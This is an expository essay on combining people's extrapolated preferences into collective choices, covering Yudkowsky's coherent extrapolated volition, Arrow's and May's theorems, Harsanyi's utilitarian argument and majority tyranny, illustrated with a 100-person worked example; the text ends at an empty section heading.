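# Combining people's extrapolated preferences without majority tyranny

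## What it means to combine extrapolated preferences

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Combining extrapolated preferences means turning those of many people into one collective choice. The problem belongs to both social choice theory and AI safety. Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, began with Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. In AI safety, the problem dates from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree about. He called this proposal coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

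Better information and longer thought would presumably settle some disagreements between people, but nobody has shown that they would settle all of them. When people still disagree, a rule is needed to turn their preferences into one decision. The two most familiar rules, majority vote and averaging, can both leave a minority with nothing.

### Stated and extrapolated preferences

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of extrapolated preferences with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him. His stated preference is for box A, but his extrapolated preference is for box B. Correcting his belief about where the diamond is would change his stated preference to box B, but not his wish for the diamond.

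Extrapolation might do more than correct factual mistakes like Fred's. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes three directions for extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge (with, to some degree, more self-control). A man bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time. A woman who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and believes she does it out of goodness, might change her mind if she saw how much of her motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

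Yudkowsky graded these cases by how far the extrapolated person stands from the actual one. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, they would first need extended education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present person would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The diamond is a short-distance case and a good introduction, but it is slightly misleading because anybody can check the answer by opening the boxes. Nobody can directly check what Fred would think about property or punishment after a century of reflection. Yudkowsky called the procedure for working this out "the dynamic", and described what it does only as "something complicated". He also thought that people should keep to short distances when dealing with each other, and accept Fred's disagreement if he has heard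 the argument, because humans extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

### Why anyone wants a collective version

Fred's diamond involves only Fred, but many choices have a single outcome that everyone has to live with. In Arbital's small-scale example, two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. For a very powerful AI, the shared outcome might be the whole human future, which raises the question of whose wishes its builders should consult. Yudkowsky held that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who programs the AI, as they would have if only the winner's wishes counted.

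One advantage of a procedure that counts everybody is that rivals can accept it before they know its result. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want the other's figure programmed into an AI, and a figure halfway between would please neither, but both can agree to give the AI a sound general method for weighing evidence and let it work out the answer. The comparison holds only partly, because an electron has one mass, while Arbital says that people probably do not all carry the same implicit moral questions. Two people could therefore follow the agreed method perfectly and still want different things. Agreement is also easier to get while nobody can guess the result, so a group that already expects to be outnumbered has less reason to accept the procedure.

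Yudkowsky considered the objection that each person should get their own extrapolated wish, with no collective step, and coined the phrase "tyranny of the extrapolated majority" in raising it. He replied that a collective procedure could later return decisions to individuals, but an individual procedure could not revise the rules about where one person's wishes stop and another's begin, so the programmers' original rules would stand forever. This is a fair argument against fixing those rules too early. It does much less to protect a minority, because whether the collective procedure protects them depends on how it combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky's answer, one of several, was to require coherence, meaning strong and settled agreement that is not countered by strong disagreement.

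### Rankings, utilities and lotteries

Rules for combining preferences differ in what they need to know about each person, and four terms cover most of it.

An ordinal preference only ranks options. For example, Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Cardinal utilities are numbers whose differences also show how strong those preferences are. If tea is 1, coffee 0.6 and water 0, then going from water to coffee matters one and a half times as much to Ann as going from coffee to tea. A lottery gives each option a probability, such as an even chance of tea or water. Its expected utility is the average of the options' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The even chance is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to Ann, so she would rather have coffee for certain.

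The lotteries also determine the numerical utilities. Suppose Ann can have either coffee for certain or a lottery that gives her tea or water. If she is indifferent between them when the chance of tea is 60 per cent, coffee has a utility of 0.6 on a scale where water is 0 and tea is 1. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are with thermometers, so multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten and adding three would represent the same preferences. Her utilities alone therefore cannot show whether she cares about tea more than Ben does, and any rule that adds her utility to his needs a further assumption about a common scale.

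### Arrow's theorem

An aggregation rule takes everyone's preferences and returns one collective choice, ranking or lottery. In 1785 Condorcet showed that the obvious rule, a majority vote between each pair of options, can produce circular group preferences even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of the group ranks three options x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

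Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could do better, and wrote down what it would have to achieve. In plain words, and following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, his five conditions are these:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It must return a complete ranking of the options, with no circles.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group must prefer x to y.
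- The group's ranking of x against y must depend only on how people rank x against y, and not on what they think of some third option.
- No single person may get their way on every pair of options regardless of what everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets all five conditions. The proof applies whether the rankings come from ballots or from idealised versions of the voters, so extrapolating preferences does not by itself avoid the problem.

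The political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen drew a narrower lesson, that rankings contain too little information for good collective choices. His reading has held up better because it shows where to look for a solution. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if each person has a cardinal utility, as long as utilities can't be compared between people. If gains and losses can be compared between people, adding up utilities meets all five conditions, restated for utilities instead of rankings. If levels of welfare can be compared instead, ranking options by how the worst-off person fares also meets them.

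Every workable rule, then, gives up something in Arrow's set-up, and the main candidates give up different things:

- Majority voting on pairs keeps every condition except the second. It can go in circles.
- Averaging keeps the five conditions and abandons Arrow's restriction to rankings. It needs utilities on a common scale.
- Acting only on agreement, in its strict form of unanimity, avoids circles but gives up completeness. On many pairs of options it returns no verdict.
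- Rules that give each view a chance in proportion to its support return a lottery, where Arrow required a ranking.
- Rules that share out many decisions let the result on one question depend on who won the others, which goes against the spirit of the fourth condition.
- Bargaining in the manner of John Nash multiplies together everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. It needs utilities but no common scale. The price is again the fourth condition, since the ranking of two options depends on how far each lies from a third.
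- Letting people decide separately, each within their own domain, can collide with the third condition. Sen showed that even two people with one private matter each may be enough to produce a conflict with what everybody prefers.

The first condition differs from the others because extrapolation might loosen it without anybody changing the rule. Majority voting never goes in circles if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which researchers recorded people's preferences before and after group deliberation, with results consistent with discussion moving preferences towards this pattern. Such a shift would make circles less likely but would not help a minority, since 70 people at one end of a line and 30 at the other also fit the pattern.

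### Majority tyranny and the persistent minority

Majority tyranny means a majority deciding everything its own way and seriously harming a minority. The worry predates modern social choice theory. In *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay defending the proposed American constitution, Madison reported complaints that governments settled measures by "the superior force of an interested and over-bearing majority". When a law concerns private debts, for example, creditors and debtors are both parties to the case and judges of it, and the larger group can be expected to win. With taxes, the majority saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority. Madison saw that voting protects people from a selfish minority, because everyone else can outvote it, but allows a selfish majority to get its way.

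His remedy was a large republic, which contains so many interests that no single one is likely to command a majority, and any that does will find it harder to organise. By the same reasoning, a procedure covering all of humanity should be fairly safe as long as no single bloc holds a majority across the whole population. But the difficulty of organising offers no protection when an aggregation rule combines people's shared preferences without their having to coordinate.

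In *Democracy in America* (first volume 1835), Tocqueville asked why anyone who would refuse absolute power to one man would trust a majority with it, since "men are not apt to change their characters by agglomeration". He also distinguished tyranny from arbitrary power, noting that tyranny can work entirely through the law. So a rule can run exactly as its designers intended, with every vote counted honestly, and still produce tyranny.

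Tocqueville also noticed why losers in the United States mostly put up with losing. All parties accepted the majority's rights because they all hoped to use those rights themselves one day. He contrasted this with communities where the minority "can never hope to draw over the majority to their side", because they would have to give up the very thing in dispute to do so. Such a group is now called a persistent minority, meaning one that is outvoted on issue after issue. Tocqueville's example was an aristocracy clinging to its privileges, which few readers will sympathize with, but the definition does not require that the minority be right.

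People who object to majority decisions may be making any of three complaints. One is just that they lost a vote. This is the weakest, since somebody loses whenever people disagree and only one thing can happen.

Counting defeats does not show whether some people always lose. Suppose 100 people face ten decisions, each of which splits them 70 to 30. That makes 300 individual defeats, whoever is on the losing side each time. If the losing side changes from one decision to the next, each person might lose three times and win seven. If the sides never change, 30 people lose all ten decisions and the other 70 lose none.

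The most serious complaint is about losing something vital, even if it happens only once. Tocqueville described a mob in Baltimore in 1812 that attacked the editors of a newspaper opposed to the war, killing one and leaving the others for dead. A jury acquitted the killers. In Pennsylvania, he learned that free Black citizens had the legal right to vote but stayed away from the polls because they feared violence.

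A remedy for one of these complaints may do nothing for another. Taking turns helps people who always lose, but later turns could not have made up for the editor's death. A guaranteed right to life and safety would have covered him, but it would still let a group lose every ordinary question forever. According to the encyclopedia article *Tyranny of the Majority*, proportional representation was among the reforms John Stuart Mill advocated in 1861 to guard against majority tyranny. It guarantees a minority seats, but a minority with 30 seats in a parliament of 100 can still lose every vote by 70 to 30.

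### An example with 100 people

A small example lets us compare the rules. One hundred people must settle on one of four options. Seventy are type 1 and thirty are type 2, and everyone of the same type has the same utilities.

| Option | Utility to each type 1 person (70 people) | Utility to each type 2 person (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A, type 1's favourite | 1 | 0 |
| B, type 2's favourite | 0 | 1 |
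| C, a compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D, nothing done | 0 | 0 |

The numbers stand for extrapolated preferences, so nobody is making Fred's mistake about the boxes, and further reflection would not lead the two types to agree. As with Ann's coffee, the 0.6 means that each person is indifferent between C for certain and a 60 per cent chance of their favourite with D otherwise. The table assumes that a utility of 1 counts the same in both columns, which is contestable. D is also the disagreement point, the result if the two groups cannot agree.

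No option gives anyone less than 0, so a type 2 person who ends up with A is no worse off than if nothing had happened. Some people in the example lose out, but no one loses anything vital. Replacing one of the zeros with a large negative number would add such a loss. The example would include a persistent minority if the same hundred people faced the same choice repeatedly, with the numbers unchanged.

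## The case for majority rule and for averaging

In the 100-person example, majority rule and averaging both lead to option A, which gives the thirty type 2 people nothing, but there are serious arguments for both rules. Majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four modest conditions, and under certain assumptions it gives people the best chance of being on the winning side. Averaging follows from three premises about risk and agreement that don't themselves refer to averages.

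### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options by voting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the rule has to meet four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result must stay the same.
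- Neutrality: if everybody switches sides, the result must switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and somebody changes their vote in its favour, that option must win.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose 100 people split 50 to 50 between A and B, and then everybody switches sides. Neutrality requires the result to flip, but anonymity requires it to stay the same, because the count is still 50 to 50. Only a tie satisfies both. If one person then moves from B to A, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for A, and further moves to A cannot undo it. So A wins with 51 votes or more, and by neutrality so does B. A similar argument covers odd numbers of voters.

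Anyone who wants a different rule for such choices therefore has to say which condition they would give up. Giving some people extra votes breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds to change a law breaks neutrality, because the existing law can survive with just over a third of the vote. Sometimes this bias toward one option is intended, as when a jury trial starts from a presumption of innocence. Requiring two thirds for either option to win breaks positive responsiveness, because one extra vote usually doesn't break a deadlock.

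None of the four conditions concerns what happens to the losers, and the votes don't record how much the result matters to each person. May also required the rule to always return a single result, either a win for one option or a tie, according to *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009), a set of slides on May's paper. A lottery giving A a 70 per cent chance and B a 30 per cent chance would treat voters alike, treat options alike and respond to every vote, but this requirement excludes it. May's theorem therefore singles out majority rule among rules with definite results, and leaves open whether a lottery would be better.

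The theorem covers only two options. With four, the natural extension is to vote on every pair, and in the example A wins all three of its votes. It beats B and C by 70 to 30, and it beats D by 70 to 0 because type 2 people are indifferent between A and D.

### The chance of being on the winning side

The political scientist Douglas Rae gave a more selfish reason to accept majority rule, and Taylor (1969) proved his result in *Critique and comment*. Suppose you have to choose a voting rule before you know what the votes will be about. On each issue you are equally likely to favour either side, whatever everyone else favours. You get a utility of 1 when the group decides your way and 0 when it doesn't. Among rules that treat voters alike, majority rule then gives you the highest expected utility.

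With three voters, an example the textbook chapter *The Majority Rule* also uses, there are eight equally likely combinations of votes for and against a change. Under majority rule, you lose only when both of the others disagree with you, which happens in two of the eight cases, so you win 75 per cent of the time. If a change needs all three votes, you win in the four cases where you oppose it and the one where everybody supports it, or 62.5 per cent of the time. If one of the three is a dictator, he always wins and the others each win half the time, for an average of 67 per cent. No rule can do better on average than majority rule, because majority rule puts the larger group on the winning side of every issue.

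The result also depends on everyone having the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) generalised it by showing that when stakes differ, total utility is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. If the choice between A and B mattered three times as much to each type 2 person as to each type 1 person, the weighted vote would be 90 to 70 for B, but ordinary majority rule would still choose A. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, describe majority rule's results as "robust to the intensity of the minority preferences", which is a problem when the minority has much more at stake.

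Real elections may soften this a little. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, majority rule in a large election selects the option with the higher total utility, because people who feel strongly are more likely to vote. In one of the paper's examples, supporters of the winning option are at least nine times as likely to vote as its opponents. But an aggregation rule that counts everybody's extrapolated preferences loses this effect, because nobody can show strong feeling by making the effort to vote.

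Condorcet defended majority rule on different grounds, for votes about matters of fact. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, independently of the others, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to pool people's judgments while they are still working out the facts, but not to favour the seventy in the example, because their disagreement with the thirty remains after everybody has corrected their mistakes.

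### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging does use information about how much people care. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He started from three premises, here in a slightly strengthened modern form:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility.
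2. The collective ranking of lotteries follows expected utility too.
3. The collective ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they rank equal. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one ranks higher.

It follows that collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is surprising, since none of the premises involves adding people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the sum to the way probabilities combine. Their argument for two people, here Ann and Ben, starts with V(a, b), the collective utility of an outcome worth a to Ann and b to Ben. Both a and b are on scales from 0 to 1, and V(0, 0) is set to 0.

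1. Consider two lotteries on a fair coin. In one, heads gives Ann a and Ben b, and tails gives them both 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Ben b.
2. Either way, Ann has a half chance of a and Ben has a half chance of b. Both are indifferent, so the collective ranking must put the two lotteries level.
3. The collective ranking follows expected utility, so ½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b). Since V(0, 0) is 0, this simplifies to V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
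4. Ann is indifferent between a for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise, because that is how her utilities got their numbers. If Ben gets 0 throughout, he is indifferent as well. So V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0), and by the same reasoning V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).
5. Call V(1, 0) Ann's weight, w, and V(0, 1) Ben's weight, v. Then V(a, b) = wa + vb.

The coin-toss argument requires that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades but didn't state it until 1992. Other proofs don't need it, but without it the premises may be consistent with more than one set of weights.

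The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise of impartiality and a common utility scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. In the 100-person example, A has the highest total under equal weights. C would have the highest total if each type 2 person had between about 1.6 and 3.5 times the weight of a type 1 person, and B would have it above 3.5. The theorem also applies only to averaging utilities, not to averaging the scoring weights that people would put on different criteria. Averaging those scoring weights can fail minorities in a different way.

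### Not knowing who you will be

In Harsanyi's second argument, you choose between the four options without knowing which of the hundred people you will be, with an equal chance of being each. You would take on that person's tastes as well as their place, so you would get nothing from A if you turned out to be type 2. You have a 70 per cent chance of being type 1, so A is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 to you. B is worth 0.30, and C is worth 0.60 whoever you are. A rational chooser in this position would rank the options by their averages, even if she cared only about herself.

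This picture of impartiality is appealing because the chooser has no group of her own to favour. But it replaces the thirty type 2 people, who are certain to get nothing, with one person who has a 30 per cent risk of getting nothing and a 70 per cent chance of A to make up for it.

Amartya Sen raised a separate difficulty about what the utilities measure. They come from people's choices between lotteries and need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility that is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities can therefore favour the worse off, but only to the extent that people are cautious about risks to their own well-being. The 0.6 for C in the earlier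 example came from choices between lotteries, so it already includes any such caution, and type 2 people get no extra weight for being worse off.

### Solving the example

The average for A is (70 × 1 + 30 × 0) / 100 = 0.70. The table shows the other averages, and what the averages would be if everyone valued the compromise C at 0.8 instead of 0.6.

| Option | Average utility | Average if C is worth 0.8 |
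|---|---|---|
| A, type 1's favourite | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B, type 2's favourite | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C, a compromise | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| D, nothing done | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, both rules choose A with certainty, and every type 2 person gets 0. If C were chosen instead, the type 1 people would lose 0.4 each, or 28 in total, and the type 2 people would gain 0.6 each, or only 18 in total.

If C is worth 0.8 to everyone, moving from A to C means the type 1 people lose 14 in total and the type 2 people gain 24, so averaging selects C. Majority rule still selects A, and would even if C were worth 0.99 to everyone, because seventy people would still slightly prefer A. The main advantage of averaging for a minority is that it selects a compromise when the majority would lose little. It doesn't help the minority when the majority would lose a lot, and it gives the same result as a majority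 vote when A and B are the only options and everyone has the same amount at stake.

### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's second premise, that the collective ranking should follow expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, Ann or Ben. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin. If giving it to Ann ranks equal to giving it to Ben, expected utility requires the coin toss to rank equal to both. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance.

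A legal case supports Diamond's view. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force some of the passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial held that drawing lots would have been the fairest way to choose the victims. The same number of people might have died if they had drawn lots, so the judge was objecting to how Holmes and the others chose them.

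Harsanyi replied in 1975 that using a lottery does not make a decision fairer. Even if it did, he added, artificial lotteries would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and life history are already "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Hardly anybody thinks that shuffling everyone's genes at random would make the world fairer. A related worry is that if tossing a coin is better than just giving Ann the good, then after Ann wins it should be better to toss again, and so on forever.

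Epstein and Segal have a good answer to the worry about endless tossing. Once Ann has won a fair toss, Ben has had his chance, so the two no longer have equal claims. They similarly argue that people may already have had equal prospects in nature's draw of genes. In the 100-person example, though, that would mean the thirty type 2 people once had a fair chance of being type 1, which is hard to make sense of if their values are part of who they are.

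Even so, valuing fair chances doesn't necessarily help the minority. Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's second premise with weaker conditions that favour a coin toss between equally ranked options when people disagree about them. In the simplest version for two people, collective utility is the product of their expected utilities. Giving the good to Ann is then worth 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For larger groups, their formula that treats everyone alike equals the square of the average utility minus a small penalty for inequality. With 100 people, the penalty is at most one ninety-ninth of the variance, a measure of spread. At that maximum, A is worth about 0.488 and C 0.36 in the example, and no lottery among the four options does better than A. Diamond's case is persuasive because Ann and Ben have equal claims, so giving thirty people a chance against seventy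 needs some further argument.

### How defenders of averaging answer the charge of tyranny

The most direct defense of averaging is that it already counts the minority's losses. This is partly right. Suppose A were bad for type 2 people, at −1 each instead of 0. Its average would fall to 0.40, and averaging would select C, while majority rule would still select A. But averaging is much less sensitive to harm that falls on a few people. If A gave one type 2 person −5 and the other twenty-nine 0, its average would be 0.65 and it would still beat C. C would win only if that person's loss exceeded 10, which is ten times what A is worth to a type 1 person.

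Defenders also point out that protecting the minority lowers total welfare whenever it changes the result, because averaging already selects the option with the highest total. In the example, choosing C lowers the total from 70 to 60 and raises each type 2 person's welfare from 0 to 0.6. Someone can understand this loss and still think the protection is worth it.

Harsanyi's theorem strengthens the point by showing that some protections leave everybody worse off. Suppose a collective ranking follows expected utility but gives extra weight to equality. It might rank an outcome worth 0.45 each to Ann and Ben above either outcome in which one gets 1 and the other gets 0. It must then also rank the equal outcome above a coin toss between the two unequal ones. But the toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would prefer it.

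A critic can reply that unanimity should bind the collective ranking only when people agree about outcomes, not when they agree about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, which makes their agreement a bad reason to let them fight. This example has less force for extrapolated preferences, because two well-informed men would not both expect to win. Ann and Ben agree about the odds of a fair coin, so their unanimous preference is much harder to dismiss.

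Defenders of both rules can also say that winners and losers change places over many issues, so nobody loses every time. Nitzan and Nitzan quote earlier work arguing that a majority's power to decide an issue is less menacing than tyranny of the majority, because no permanent group holds it.

The reply fails for a persistent minority. If thirty people always want the opposite of what the other seventy want, they lose every vote, even if they are equally likely to favour either option on each new issue, because their preferences are not independent of everyone else's. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) compared voting rules that treat voters alike and give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. They found that, from the standpoint of people who do not yet know their own preferences, majority rule is often the best of these rules for everyone,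 but another rule is sometimes better for everyone when preferences are correlated.

Changing places also doesn't help against a single loss as serious as the Baltimore editor's death, or when a single decision settles most of what people care about, as a decision about the whole human future might.

This reply raises a further problem for averaging. Suppose people face ten decisions that each split 70 to 30, and the sides never change. A person who does not know which side she will be on has a 70 per cent chance of winning all ten and a 30 per cent chance of losing all ten. She expects to win seven, as she would if the sides were reshuffled before each decision. Unless a tenth straight defeat hurts more than a first, the average utility is the same in both cases, so a defender of averaging who thinks it matters that people take turns losing must care about something besides the average.

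## Acting only where extrapolated wishes agree

Majority rule and averaging can select an option even when people disagree deeply. Coherent extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky first described it, has the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. A minority can therefore stop a majority's plan by objecting strongly enough, even if it could never win a vote. How well this protects the minority depends on how strong the objection has to be and on who is better off if the AI doesn't act.

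### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolated wishes are more reliable than others, so the AI has to judge their quality before comparing them. Yudkowsky used three measures, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace:

- Spread is how unpredictable a wish is. If the AI can only give odds on whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his wish has spread.
- Muddle is how far a wish contradicts itself. Fred's wish is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
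- Distance is the gap between the extrapolated person and the actual one, which is short in the case of Fred's diamond.

A wish can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, after a thousand years of reflection, Fred might clearly and predictably want something that he could not begin to understand today.

### What raises and lowers coherence

Coherence, Yudkowsky's term for strong, settled agreement, requires wishes with little spread or muddle on the point in question. It increases when more people actively agree, and when they back their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It decreases when more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less.

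In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. A majority vote would go to the 60 per cent. Averaging could favour the 10 per cent only if each of them cared more than six times as much as each person on the other side. Under the coherence rule a smaller difference might be enough, because he thought it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. He gave no formula, but if opposition counted double, for example, the 10 per cent would only need to care more than three times as much.

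The example is also an easy case, because the minority has every advantage except numbers. It gives no guidance when 60 per cent and 10 per cent both have strong, clear wishes. Even when the 10 per cent succeed, they only block what the others wanted. To get their own plan adopted, they would need to create coherence, which is harder than preventing it.

### Why "no" counts for more than "yes"

The amount of agreement the AI needs also depends on what it would do. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Preventing one particular disaster leaves people free to do almost anything else. Ruling something out by mistake would therefore usually harm people less than mistakenly steering everyone into one particular way of life, which would leave them free to do very little.

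Spread, muddle and distance widen this gap because they weaken the case for preventing something less than the case for causing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

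The coherence rule gives objectors a graded veto, which grows stronger with their number, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are. On a jury that must be unanimous, by contrast, one juror can block a verdict however weak her reasons are. The coherence rule also requires a stronger objection to stop the AI from preventing something than to stop it from bringing something about.

Questions that people can't agree on stay open. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI is supposed to keep the options available until they decide. If the extrapolation as a whole becomes too chaotic, the AI must not guess, and should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely.

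Yudkowsky insisted that the procedure should not force people's wishes to agree, and he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent. He would allow a short search for agreement. The AI could extrapolate further, as long as the result did not conflict with vetoes from people's more distant selves, and then try one alternative order of steps. If that also failed, the AI should give up.

He did expect some agreement, partly because hatred tends to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other. Hatreds don't balance, however, when one side is much larger. If seventy people hate thirty and the thirty hate them back, the thirty still have to rely on the veto.

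### Applying the rule to the 100-person example

In the 100-person example, both types have clear preferences and neither preference is minor, so the 60 and 10 per cent comparison doesn't determine the outcome. Applying the rule requires a measure of disagreement, which Yudkowsky did not supply. One possible measure is how much each person would lose compared with getting their favourite option.

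| Option | People who prefer it to D | Loss to each type 1 person | Loss to each type 2 person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, type 1's favourite | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| B, type 2's favourite | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| C, a compromise | 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D, nothing done | – | 1 | 1 |

D is the easiest option to judge, because all one hundred people prefer C to it. A has seventy supporters but is contested, because thirty people would lose as much as the scale allows. B has the same problem with more objectors.

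Whether C passes depends on how large a loss counts as strong disagreement. If a loss of 1 counts and a loss of 0.4 does not, the thirty block A, the seventy block B, and C goes ahead. This is the rule at its best, since it selects the compromise where majority rule and averaging both selected A. But if a loss of 0.4 is enough to block an option, everyone blocks C as well. No option passes, and the group ends up with D, which everyone agreed was bad, because they did not agree on what to do instead.

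Yudkowsky never set this threshold. The AI could not derive it from humanity's extrapolated wishes, because it would already need a threshold to determine what those wishes agree on. The closest he came to a number was to write that if the AI were 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, that might be enough for it to write the procedure that replaces the first one. That would require a large majority, but one well short of unanimity.

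How disagreement is measured matters as much as the threshold. Suppose people may object only if an option would leave them worse off than D. Type 2 people get 0 from both A and D, so they could not object to A, and even a rule of strict unanimity would let the seventy take everything. If A were worth −1 to type 2 people, they could object on either measure. A veto therefore protects people who would be harmed more reliably than people who would only be left out.

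### Why Yudkowsky demoted the rule

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules. He decided that he had confused the initial dynamic with what he called a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI would run, to find out what solution humanity wants, while a Nice Place to Live is a world that people might choose to inhabit afterwards. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to the Nice Place to Live, as auxiliary rules that people could choose to adopt.

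Yudkowsky worried that requiring compromise could create inertia. The programmers' first procedure, the initial dynamic, will probably contain mistakes that humanity's extrapolated wishes are supposed to correct. Suppose 95 per cent of people clearly want a better procedure and 5 per cent strongly object. If the 5 per cent can force a compromise, some of the mistakes stay. If the 95 per cent then try to abolish the requirement to compromise, they have to compromise about that too. Yudkowsky therefore wanted compromise when people write ordinary rules, but thought that a side that won strongly enough might need to be able to rewrite the procedure itself. The initial dynamic could still include the coherence rules, provided that they did not create this inertia.

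This is a good argument against fixing the programmers' guesses forever, and it matches Yudkowsky's reason for starting with a collective procedure instead of giving each person their own extrapolated wish. But it would leave a minority with no veto over replacing the procedure, which may be the decision where they need one most. A group could block an unwelcome policy under the old procedure and then lose its power to block anything under the new one. Yudkowsky admitted that a large enough majority might even vote to disenfranchise everybody else, so the minority would be protected only as long as the majority wanted.

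### Leaving disputes alone

Arbital's later account keeps acting on agreement but drops most of the mechanism. The AI should ignore the places where people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a hostile AI to turn them into paperclips, while still wanting different toppings on their pizza. A friendly AI would protect them from the hostile AI and let them choose their own toppings. On Arbital's account, if wishes failed to cohere everywhere, even about the paperclips, that would be a sign that somebody had defined extrapolation badly.

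Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions one after another until one passes, because that one would probably just be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

Strength of feeling still counts in this version. Arbital compares CEV to a parliament whose members can use most of their limited influence on the issues they care about most. Its main example is animal welfare. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed this should be able to prevent it. Animal-rights activists would then not need to seize control of the AI. But like the 60 and 10 per cent case, this example relies on the majority not caring very much.

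Pizza toppings are an easy case because each person can have a different one. If the AI does nothing about the disagreement, everyone still gets what they want. A shared choice is harder. In Arbital's juice example, the person bringing juice should choose a kind that both people would like, if there is one. If there isn't, Arbital suggests finding a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and deciding who wins by a coin toss or something similar. Even Arbital, then, does not recommend leaving people thirsty because they disagree, and some other rule is needed when doing nothing would be bad for everyone.

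### Looking for a blend

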